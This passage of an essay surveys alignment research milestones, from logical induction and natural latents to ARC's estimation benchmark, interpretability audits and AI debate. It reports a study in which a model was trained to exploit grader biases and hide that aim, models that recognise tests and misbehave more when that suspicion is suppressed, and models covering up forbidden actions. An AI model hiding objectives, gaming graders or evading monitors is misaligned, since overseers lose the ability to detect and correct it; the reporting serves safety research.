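Nobody could run the diamond program to test it, and running it would be dangerous because it would take apart anything that contained carbon. The judges would instead need a theorem that the program makes nearly as much diamond as possible in every world of some broad class. Stating this theorem requires a definition of diamond that applies in worlds whose physics the programmer doesn't know, and finding that definition is the hard part of the problem. A proof checker could confirm the proof, but it couldn't check whether the definition is correct.

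Outsiders could partly test the program by building small simulated worlds, describing a pattern in crude terms to a scaled-down version, and checking whether it kept making that pattern after it discovered the true rules. Success would be useful evidence, though mainly about worlds of that kind.

*Unbounded analysis* describes two kinds of false solution. The first assumes the difficulty away. For example, an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals could check the successor by simulating it exactly, but the agent would then have to be larger than its successor, so it could never approve an equal. The second hides the difficulty in an undefined term, like a chess program that picks the move with the highest "goodness" but leaves that function blank. In both cases, one warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write. Checking for these faults is a good habit for honest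 researchers, but two experts could easily disagree about whether a solution had assumed away the hard part. Soares himself now doubts that institutions could recognise a real solution.

### Logical induction

MIRI solved one of its problems in a form that outsiders can check. To see the problem, suppose someone wants to bet on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Until they compute it, 10% seems a sensible probability. Ordinary probability theory rules this out because it assumes that people already know every consequence of what they know. If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

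*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces perfect consistency with a weaker requirement, defined using an imaginary market that sells shares in every mathematical statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and its price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement. Over time, a slow theorem prover announces more statements it has proved. Traders can use any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, the usual standard for a reasonably fast program. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

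If the price of a statement swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader who never held more than one share could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60. Her profits would grow without limit, though she never had more than 40 cents at risk. A logical inductor can't allow unlimited profit at limited risk, so each of its prices must eventually settle. It also can't keep pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for later and later digits of π. A trader could sell those shares and pay out a dollar on only a tenth of them, earning an average of 20 cents a share. The price must approach 10 cents, provided that no fast method predicts the digits.

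Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm lists all possible traders and combines them into one. Trader number k, with a budget of b dollars, gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), so the combined trader can never lose more than $2. Each day the algorithm finds prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. If any one trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, and the prices prevent that.

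Philosophers and mathematicians had been proposing requirements for this kind of reasoner since at least 1950. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17, and their algorithm meets the first 12. It can't meet the 13th, which conflicts with some of the others. It fails two more because it is inefficient and has no way to select what is worth reasoning about, and it is unclear whether it meets the last two. The researchers chose the list themselves, but most of the requirements were older than the solution, and anyone with the training can check the proofs. This result is the closest agent foundations has come to reaching a checkable milestone.

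Most of the guarantees describe only what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable formula can predict how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a provable statement. With such a formula, people could find out whether any statement had a proof by waiting the predicted time and checking whether the inductor had become confident of it. Logicians have known since 1936 that no program can do this for every statement. A reasoner could therefore satisfy all the theorems and still be badly wrong about a particular question for longer than the age of the universe.

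Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In the ten years since, nobody seems to have built a working system on it, but theorists have used it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of how to make decisions without knowing every logical consequence. The market idea also appears in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024).

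Levine describes another result from the same circle of researchers. Two programs that can read each other's code play a game in which each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A theorem in logic implies that two FairBots will both find a proof and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Researchers have since checked proofs of this kind in Lean. If a FairBot searches only proofs of up to k symbols, two copies still cooperate once k is large enough. Levine lists finding an explicit value for k as an open problem, and an outsider could easily tell when someone had solved it.

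### How precise must a theory be?

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised the belief that rationality has a simple, exact theory, as momentum does, which he called "realism about rationality". He thought rationality was more like evolutionary fitness, a useful idea that no biologist can turn into a formula for a particular animal. Abram Demski of MIRI replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that the case for studying it didn't depend much on which comparison was right. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, then proposed a more precise way to state the disagreement.

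His main example was computing. A programmer who writes x + y in Python doesn't need to know how the machine adds. Python carries out the sum with simpler instructions, which run on circuits of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Each level is an abstraction, a simplified description that lets people ignore the details below it. An abstraction leaks if they sometimes have to think about those details anyway. The binary search bug in Java was a leak, because Java's ordinary integers have a maximum size and the integers in the proof did not. The same code would have worked in Python, whose integers can grow until the memory runs out.

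Engineers can build a search engine on top of logic gates only because the levels in between almost always behave as specified. Shah argued that a relatively imprecise theory can guide work directly on its subject but can't support anything two or more levels above it. For example, suppose a theory's predictions are right 90% of the time. Relying on one prediction will usually be fine, but a component that needs ten of them to hold will work 35% of the time, and a system that needs ten such components will work about once in 38,000 attempts. If the predictions are right 99.99% of the time, the same system will work 99% of the time.

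Shah saw at least two steps between MIRI's theories and a safe AI system. The theory would have to change how people do machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce the system. He guessed that no theory of rationality would ever be precise enough for that. He was more hopeful about rough concepts in machine learning safety, because they apply directly to the systems people build.

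*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) defines a precise theory as one that can scale to two or more levels. That makes Shah's rule true by definition, so no one can use it to judge in advance whether a theory is ready. People would need a way to measure precision before they build the upper levels.

Demski answered that biologists have built on fitness, for example with the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. He also thought that confidence in a system's safety should come from an argument with few assumptions, each very likely, rather than from a theory that predicts everything well. Shah replied that those assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. Cryptography partly supports both views. Engineers have built whole protocols on one or two hardness assumptions, but SSH failed because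 the model in its proof left out how real packets arrive.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, compared the theory she wants to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Cryptographers learn from complexity theory what kinds of guarantee they can hope for, not how to write their software. She also argued that the main danger from AI is very general. A system that optimizes hard enough for an imperfect measure of what people want will tend to damage what they wanted, whatever hardware it runs on. She therefore thinks the remedy has to start from a general theory, with messier theories built on it.

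Two other replies concerned error bounds. Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, pointed out that a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because the levels above tolerate some failures. A theory with known error bars could support further levels in the same way. David Manheim, the coauthor of the 2022 paper, went further, saying that every extra level loses some accuracy even if the theory at the bottom is exact, and that what matters is whether people can calculate how much.

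Manheim's version is the better criterion, because people can apply it before they build anything. It also fits control engineering, where a crude model is good enough if the margin covers its errors. Logical induction fails this criterion, since nobody can calculate how far a given price is from its final value. Shah doubted that theories of rationality would ever have useful error bounds. He noted that theories of why neural networks work on new data mostly gave bounds too loose to help.

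Some newer results do come with bounds. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about working out an agent's model of the world from its choices. Suppose an AI doctor must pick one of two drugs for patients of two types, which it can't tell apart. Drug A works only on the first type and drug B only on the second. Testers vary the share of first-type patients, tell the AI doctor the share, and see which drug it picks. If it switches to drug A when the share passes 25%, it must think that a quarter of A's cure rate equals three quarters of B's, so it believes A is three times as effective.

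By repeating this trick, testers can reconstruct everything in the agent's causal model that bears on its goal. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the reconstruction is at most proportional to the shortfall. But the theorem assumes the testers know the agent's goal, the agent's decisions don't change the conditions they depend on, and the testers can ask unlimited questions. Another of Levine's open problems is how many questions a real test would need.

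### Building one agent or predicting any

Rice and Manheim's paper grew out of a forum post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020), which tried to identify what the two sides disagreed about. The paper separates four arguments for agent foundations. The most modest is that somebody will find some of the results useful. The second is "deconfusion", the idea that nobody can align an advanced AI system while experts are so confused about what agents are, and that any reduction in the confusion helps. The other two require a precise theory, which would let people build a safe agent from scratch in one case, and predict roughly what any agent will do, including a trained neural network, in the other.

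MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion. That goal has no obvious milestone, because people can feel less confused and still be wrong. The prediction goal demands far more of the theory but would be the easiest to test. Outsiders could give its supporters an unfamiliar AI model, ask them to predict what it will do in new situations, and compare the predictions with what it does. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for this goal, but John Wentworth, an independent researcher, did.

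Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, objected to both precise goals. He thought exact descriptions of ideal agents might, like AIXI, take too much computing power to apply to any practical AI system. The theory would also come too late if others built very powerful AI first.

### Kosoy's plans and Wentworth's Plan

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at the third of these goals, building an agent that people understand. In a comment on the 2020 post, she ranked three outcomes by the strength of the assurance they would give:

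- Plan A is a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof that the algorithm meets the definition. In place of a proof she would accept a body of theory and evidence as solid as cryptography's.
- Plan B has a proof only for an impractical algorithm. Informal arguments and experiments would then suggest that a similar, practical algorithm is just as aligned.
- Plan C has rigorous models of every way alignment could fail, with informal reasons to think that a particular algorithm avoids them all.

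She wrote that a sane civilisation would not build general AI until it could carry out Plan A. In the real world, she would use the best plan available when competing projects became too dangerous to ignore. Her post "AI Alignment Metastrategy", from the end of 2023, lists the steps in order. Researchers should stop other work on AI capabilities as far as possible and develop the theory until they can propose a way to align AI that they have high confidence in. They should then test it in ways that would do little harm if it were wrong. If the tests reveal problems, they should return to the theory, and otherwise they should try more ambitious tests. She did not say how much confidence is enough or who should decide.

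Wentworth has published "The Plan" or an update to it around the end of most years since 2021. In the 2023 version, the first step is to clear up the main confusions about agency and abstraction well enough that people can reliably read the concepts inside an AI model. The second is to find a suitable goal among those concepts and redirect the model towards it. In 2020, Wentworth described the theory he wanted as a box that takes in any agent and lets people analyse its behaviour. Kosoy thought this too ambitious because analysing arbitrary programs is almost always intractable. Wentworth later compared his aim to statistical mechanics, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking every molecule.

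| Stated step | Could an outsider confirm it? |
|---|---|
| Kosoy: a mathematical definition of alignment | They could confirm that it is precise, but not that it captures what people want |
| Kosoy: a proof that an algorithm meets the definition | Yes, with a proof checker |
| Kosoy: a practical algorithm as aligned as a proved one | Not by a fixed rule, because the comparison is informal |
| Kosoy: models of every possible failure | No; they could only find a counterexample |
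| Kosoy: low-risk tests of the theory | Yes, if someone sets the pass mark in advance |
| Wentworth: clear up the confusions about agency and abstraction | No |
| Wentworth: reliably read an AI model's concepts | Largely, if outsiders choose the models and already know the answers |
| Wentworth: redirect an AI model towards a chosen goal | In tests, but behaviour in tests may not show what the model would do elsewhere |

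Wentworth's main mathematical result, with David Lorell, is about what they call natural latents. The bias of a coin flipped a thousand times is an example. Once someone knows the bias, earlier flips don't help predict later ones, and either half of the flips is enough to estimate the bias to within a few percentage points. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if a hidden quantity has both properties, even approximately, other models that predict the same data must contain a version of it. If "carbon atom" is such a quantity, an AI system with better physics would still have a concept that people could translate into theirs, which is what the diamond maximiser requires. Nobody has shown that the concepts people care about most, such as harm or consent, have these properties.

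Outsiders check this work. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a further theorem about natural latents, and within two months Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the proof was wrong. Lorell then proved a similar result using a different measure of error. As far as anyone knows, nobody had built anything on the faulty version.

The theory has done less well in practice. In his 2024 update, Wentworth reported that he and Lorell had spent three or four months on an image editor meant to let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network. If the theory was right, these edits should have matched human concepts better than edits made with existing tools. The editor did not work very well. Because they had rushed it on purpose, they couldn't tell whether the theory or the shortcuts caused the problem, and they concluded that the project had been a mistake. It was still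 one of the few attempts in agent foundations to make something ordinary users could have judged.

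## Explaining neural networks: a test against sampling and a goal for 2027

Wentworth and Lorell couldn't tell why their image editor had disappointed them, partly because they had no separate measure of how well they understood the network inside it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, has adopted such a measure. ARC considers an explanation of a network good enough if it predicts the network's average output at least as accurately as averaging its outputs on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. Anthropic's chief executive instead set a goal that tools for looking inside AI models would reliably find most of their problems by 2027, which is now less than four weeks away.

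### The worst-case method

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC in 2021, began with a different rule. A researcher proposes a way to train a safe AI model, then tries to describe a plausible way for it to go badly wrong. If anyone can describe one, the proposal fails and the researcher changes it. The failure doesn't have to be likely, because the method should work even in the worst case.

In ARC's best-known problem, an AI model guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, and its owners want it to tell them truthfully whether the diamond is still there. They could have people judge many cases from the footage and reward the model for giving the same answers. But the model might learn to predict what a person would conclude from the footage instead of reporting what it knows. Both strategies earn the full reward until a thief fools the judges by propping a photograph of the diamond in front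 of a camera. Better equipment could help the judges detect the photograph, but a more sophisticated trick could still fool them.

In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody solved the problem.

The method gives quick feedback on paper, before anyone has built a dangerous AI model. Outsiders can confirm that a proposal has failed by following the story of how it fails, but they can't confirm that one has passed, because passing means only that nobody can think of a way for it to fail. That depends on the critics' imagination as well as on the proposal, and it can stop being true at any time. Athena's login system passed the same test when Euripides ran out of complaints, and SIKE passed it for 11 years.

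### Estimates that an argument can overturn

Known methods for proving that a large network never does certain things give ranges too wide to be useful. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for something weaker than a proof. Mathematicians often treat two quantities as unrelated unless they have a reason to think otherwise. Christiano and colleagues wanted a procedure, called a heuristic estimator, that would turn arguments based on this assumption into numerical estimates.

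For example, suppose a circuit takes three random bits, a, b and c. It outputs 1 if a and b are both 1, and b and c are also both 1. Each half of this condition holds a quarter of the time, so if we assume the halves are independent, we estimate that the circuit outputs 1 a sixteenth of the time. But both halves use b. Once someone points this out, the estimate should rise to an eighth, because the condition holds exactly when all three bits are 1. Unlike a proof, a heuristic estimate can always be overturned by a further argument.

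It is hard to decide which arguments an estimator should accept. Someone who pointed out only the connections that raise an estimate could push it far too high. The main problem Christiano and colleagues left open was whether any estimator could accept the arguments that seem valid without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explored a further condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that the next argument will double its estimate, it should double the estimate now. Conditions like these guide theorists, but an outsider can't use them to check whether anyone understands a particular network.

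### Competing with random runs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted its numerical test in 2025. Eric Neyman writes in ARC's *Competing with sampling* that the group previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress".

The benchmark is ordinary sampling. If someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error of that average is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that some other method, given the network's weights and an explanation of its structure, can always do at least as well with no more computation than the N runs. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and no human has to understand it.

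The circuit's output has a variance of 1/8 × 7/8, or 7/64. The first estimate, 1/16, was wrong by 1/16, so its squared error was 1/256. Sampling with 28 runs has the same expected squared error, 7/64 divided by 28. The first estimate is therefore more accurate than sampling when there is time for fewer than 28 runs, and less accurate when there is time for more. With the fact about b, the estimate is exact, so random runs can't improve on it.

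An explanation would be most valuable for rare events. Neyman imagines a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe happens about once in 10^18 runs. Someone who knew they were independent could measure each one separately, in about three million runs total, and multiply the results. ARC hopes to train AI models to lower such estimates, so that training could remove a catastrophic behaviour that had never occurred.

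The test as stated so far has two loopholes. First, an explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC addresses this by choosing questions about the network at random from a large set, so that a short explanation can't list all the answers. Second, sampling itself would pass the test. ARC therefore requires the method to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it must never rely on unobserved behaviour resembling observed behaviour.

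Nobody at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a formal definition of that word, but Michael Winer gives an example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Each whole number up to about a billion scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 100 of them and finds 60 scores of +1 and 40 of −1. Sampling would put the average score at 0.2. Winer instead presumes that the scores balance and that knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. His estimator therefore divides the sum of the 100 known scores, which is 20, by a billion to get 0.00000002. The true average is about −0.000025. Sampling would need about 1.6 billion runs to get that close, more than there are numbers in the list.

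Winer noted that the presumption of independence was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The presumption has had a better foundation since November 2026, when AI helped prove the hypothesis.

The same rule gives a silly answer when a pattern is real but unexplained. If the estimator had presumed an average of zero and the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs, the estimate must still be almost zero. ARC replies that such a pattern always has a reason, which a proper explanation would have included, but this is also a conjecture.

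### Random networks

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) clearest success is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with random weights. As ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* points out, such networks have no structure for an explanation to describe, so the estimation method needs only their weights.

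The method calculates how the values in each layer are distributed, one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero. A formula gives its average output as 0.40, without running the network. If a neuron in the next layer adds two independent outputs of this kind, its input averages 0.80. The method treats that input as another bell curve, with the right average and spread, and calculates an average output of 0.87. The true average is 0.80, because the sum of two such outputs is never negative and the second neuron outputs it unchanged.

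The method reduces errors like this by also tracking how lopsided the distributions are and how groups of neurons vary together. This is easier in wide networks because each neuron adds up many inputs, which brings the sum closer to a bell curve, so fewer corrections matter.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough accuracy target, their method beats sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The theorem covers neurons that compute polynomials, but the main experiments used neurons that replace negative values with zero.

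To score an estimate, they divided its squared error by the variance of the network's output, so an estimate as good as N random runs scores 1/N. They got the true averages from about 17 billion runs. At a width of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling at the most detailed setting. The theory predicts that they would beat sampling again in a wide enough network. It also predicted how fast the errors would shrink with width, and that removing two corrections would stop them shrinking. The last two predictions held, which is good evidence that the researchers understand why the method works.

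They also tested rare events, using networks with four hidden layers and the computation needed for 5,695 random runs. With that much computation, sampling is less accurate than always guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. Usually the event never occurs in the sample, and when it does, sampling greatly overestimates its probability. The new method's typical error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000. It was more accurate than every alternative the researchers tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

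These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised it for real hardware. The researchers also used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's accuracy is only assured for random weights and training changes them.

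### Trained networks

ARC's result covers random networks, which nobody needs to rely on. ARC compares it to the base case of a proof by induction, the easy first step, and expects the next step to be much harder. In a random network the corrections shrink in a known order, so a method can safely drop most of them, but training can make any of them important.

At the end of 2025, ARC was still working on networks with one very wide hidden layer and only the final weights trained. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* also describes his work on rare outputs of small trained language models. Methods that analysed the network's insides beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling. Importance sampling still relies on running the network, but it favours inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that bias.

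In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One network, with 432 weights, reads ten numbers in turn and correctly identifies the second largest about 95% of the time. A computer can measure that accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points in a moment, by running the network on ten thousand random inputs. ARC had put substantial effort into explaining this network and failed. The largest network it believed it more or less understood had 32 weights, while leading AI models have many billions.

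ARC therefore has a checkable milestone that it has not reached and that is small enough for anyone to attempt. Researchers can test a method by adding noise to the 432 weights to produce many slightly different networks, then comparing the method's average error with that of sampling. Only deciding whether the method is mechanistic requires judgment.

Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which learned structure matters, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Few researchers name a result that should count against their own programme, though Winer doesn't set a date by which this one would.

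He also explains why the weights alone may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from reading it than from running it. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to follow the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. In one version of its conjecture, finding the explanation takes at most about as much computation as training.

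Passing ARC's test on a trained network would not show that the network was safe. Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance on each run, and the budget is a million runs. The test then allows a squared error of about 10^−15. An estimate of zero has a squared error of 10^−18, so it passes even though it treats the catastrophe as impossible. ARC expects a method that matches sampling everywhere to do far better on networks with a lot of structure, and the rare-event results on random networks are encouraging. But a safety milestone would have to limit the relative error at low probabilities, which is what those experiments measured. The results are also averages over many networks, so they don't bound the error on any particular one. The worst-case method was meant to deal with particular bad cases.

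The rest of the plan is less developed. Someone has to supply a rule for which outputs count as catastrophic, and Winer writes that the most neglected part of the agenda is what to align an AI model to. ARC also hopes to notice when an AI model gets a good result for the wrong reason, for example because it fooled the cameras in the vault. Winer writes that he can't begin to say how this would work, and suspects that his colleagues can't either.

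### A goal for 2027

Most researchers in mechanistic interpretability want explanations that people can read. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that the company aimed to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also bet that within five to ten years the field would have an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI models.

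The goal has a date, but we can't check whether it has been met because he didn't define "reliably" or "most". Defining "most" requires a list of problems to count, and defining "reliably" requires a detection rate and a limit on false alarms. Suppose a company checks an AI model for 1,000 possible flaws, and the model has ten of them. A tool that finds 90% of the real flaws and wrongly reports 5% of the absent ones would produce nine correct warnings and about 50 false ones.

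An outsider could turn the goal into a rule. Experts might agree on 20 kinds of flaw and plant them in test AI models. The tool would pass if it found at least 95% of the planted flaws for each of 11 of the 20 kinds, with few false alarms. Showing a 95% detection rate with 95% confidence takes 59 tests without a miss, so 11 kinds would take 649. Automated auditors could do much of this work.

Such a rule would still cover only the flaws on the list, and planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise in normal training. This test too depends on the critics' imagination, because they can't count problems that no one has thought of.

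### One planted flaw

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a small version of this test and published it in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 biases for the automated graders that score AI models in training, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained an AI model on documents describing these biases, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from the graders. It usually hid this aim when asked about it.

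Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the AI model, knowing only that it might have been trained to behave badly. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the aim.

The blind design makes this better evidence than a demonstration in which the researchers know what to look for. But the test covered one flaw in one AI model, so three successes are weak evidence of what share of flaws such teams would find. It is also hard to tell how much interpretability contributed. Some teams used it productively, but they could also search the training data, which contained documents describing the biases that the AI model was exploiting. If a flaw arose by accident, the training data would probably contain no such documents.

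Later work partly dealt with this weakness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of an AI model to describe its internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction succeeds, the words must have carried much of the information. On an automated benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents given these descriptions beat the alternatives, and could succeed even without access to the misaligned model's training data. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

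However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the words are true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods.

### Giving up on a full explanation

Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025) that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now picks problems that matter for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for each one, and tries the simplest methods first, such as reading a model's written reasoning. It develops new methods only if those fail.

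In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the next day, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one influence on him. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The researchers learned something important about their safety tests without fully understanding how the network worked.

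In the discussion of DeepMind's announcement, one critic compared the new approach to asking Newton to predict the uses of mechanics before he had invented it. He preferred scientific approaches partly because, if one worked, people would know in advance. A defender replied that most progress comes from practical work, which could prevent a catastrophe even though people might not know beforehand that the problem is solved. The critic was asking for something close to a maturity criterion, which the defender was willing to go without.

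Anthropic's own team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining the mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better.

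The need has also become more urgent. AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Meanwhile, models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

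Anthropic now monitors its deployed AI models using tools that turn their internal activity into text, but Lindsey reports that the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is strong evidence because the people who built the tools had good reason to judge them favourably. Anthropic seems very unlikely to meet Amodei's goal if he meant the start of 2027, but it has almost 13 months left if he meant the end.

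The change of priorities may even help, since a tool can detect a problem without explaining the whole network, just as a doctor can read a scan without a complete theory of the body. But doctors know how often scans miss a tumour because the patients later fall ill. If an AI model hides a problem well, its developers may not learn that their tool missed it until the model does serious harm.

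## Debate: from a theorem about honest answers to a safety case

A second AI model might notice a problem that the developers' tools miss, and training could reward it for pointing the problem out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based a training method on this idea in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person who knows less than either model picks the winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would be the best way to win because lying would be harder than refuting a lie. They said that only experiments could show whether this is true in a given setting.

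### Counting primes

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 100. The answer is 25, but Alice, a debater, says 26. The judge can add and can check whether one number is prime, but doesn't have time to check a hundred. So Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. She says 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many. Her opponent, Bob, challenges the second count, and Alice has to split that half too. After at most seven splits, they reach a single number that she wrongly counted as prime, perhaps 91. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. If the range went up to a hundred-digit number, they would need only about 330 splits.

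Irving and colleagues proved that if the judge is a reasonably fast program and the debaters play perfectly, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge that only checks proposed answers is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as Sudoku. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger.

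The judge also has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a circuit with a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that she got wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate he means, and three more to check its output against its two inputs.

Both results allow the debaters unlimited computing power, which no real AI model has. In the prime-counting debate, Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows the true counts. The best known methods would need about 10^50 steps to compute those counts for a range up to a hundred-digit number.

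### Flaws that nobody can find

Limits on computing power can help a liar. Suppose Alice says that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large secret primes, like the numbers used in RSA. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says that no range contains a factor. One of those ten statements is false. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, so Bob knows there is a flaw. But to find the false statement he would have to factor the number, which neither of them can do. If he guesses, and Alice splits each range he picks into ten again, he has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing the range that contains the factor in all five of the first five rounds.

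This is called an obfuscated argument. In this example the judge could run the quick test too, but most arguments have no such test. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that the problem arose naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that an honest debater can then win with little more computation than the argument takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The person has to judge only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. For a legal contract, that might mean reading only a few sentences, whether the contract ran to ten pages or a thousand. The researchers also checked one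 of their main theorems, which allows for inconsistent human judges, in Lean.

The result assumes that an AI model can write out its reasoning this way, which is doubtful. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post explaining the result, calls this objection a natural complaint. An AI model that has seen millions of programs may correctly predict that one will fail without being able to explain why. Writing out every step also gives up the main appeal of the 2018 version, in which the debaters explored only the part they disagreed about.

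### Estimating instead of finding

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 version, keeps the splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Instead, he gives each of Alice's statements a probability of being true. Alice picks one she thinks he got wrong, says whether his probability is too high or too low, and then splits that statement the same way. A person judges the last statement. Alice scores points for catching Bob's errors, with more points for larger errors. For the ten ranges, Bob can say that each statement is 90% likely to be true. Since Alice doesn't know which one is false either, she can't find a probability that is far off.

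But a dishonest Bob can use the same freedom against a correct argument. Suppose a proof depends on all 100 of its steps. Bob can give each step a 99% chance of being correct, which is nearly right, and still claim the proof is certainly wrong, by supposing that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one.

The theorem therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the supporting statements can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. A number called ρ measures this. If each statement has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. The 100-step proof has a ρ of 100. But suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug, and the claim is that most of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to make that claim false, so ρ is only about 4.

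If a correct argument is unstable, Alice loses, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. The theorem also assumes that an honest Alice knows the right answer to every statement that might come up. If both assumptions hold often enough, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly once Bob has adapted to whatever she does and neither debater can do better. That requirement is very demanding. With a ρ of 4 and five levels of splitting, the theorem limits Alice's errors to 5% only if each assumption fails for no more than about one question in 410,000.

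Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of statements she makes at once. This part of the bound is about 11 billion for ten statements and impractically large for 99 studies. The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him uses the correct answers, so nobody can run it, and real training would have to find him some other way.

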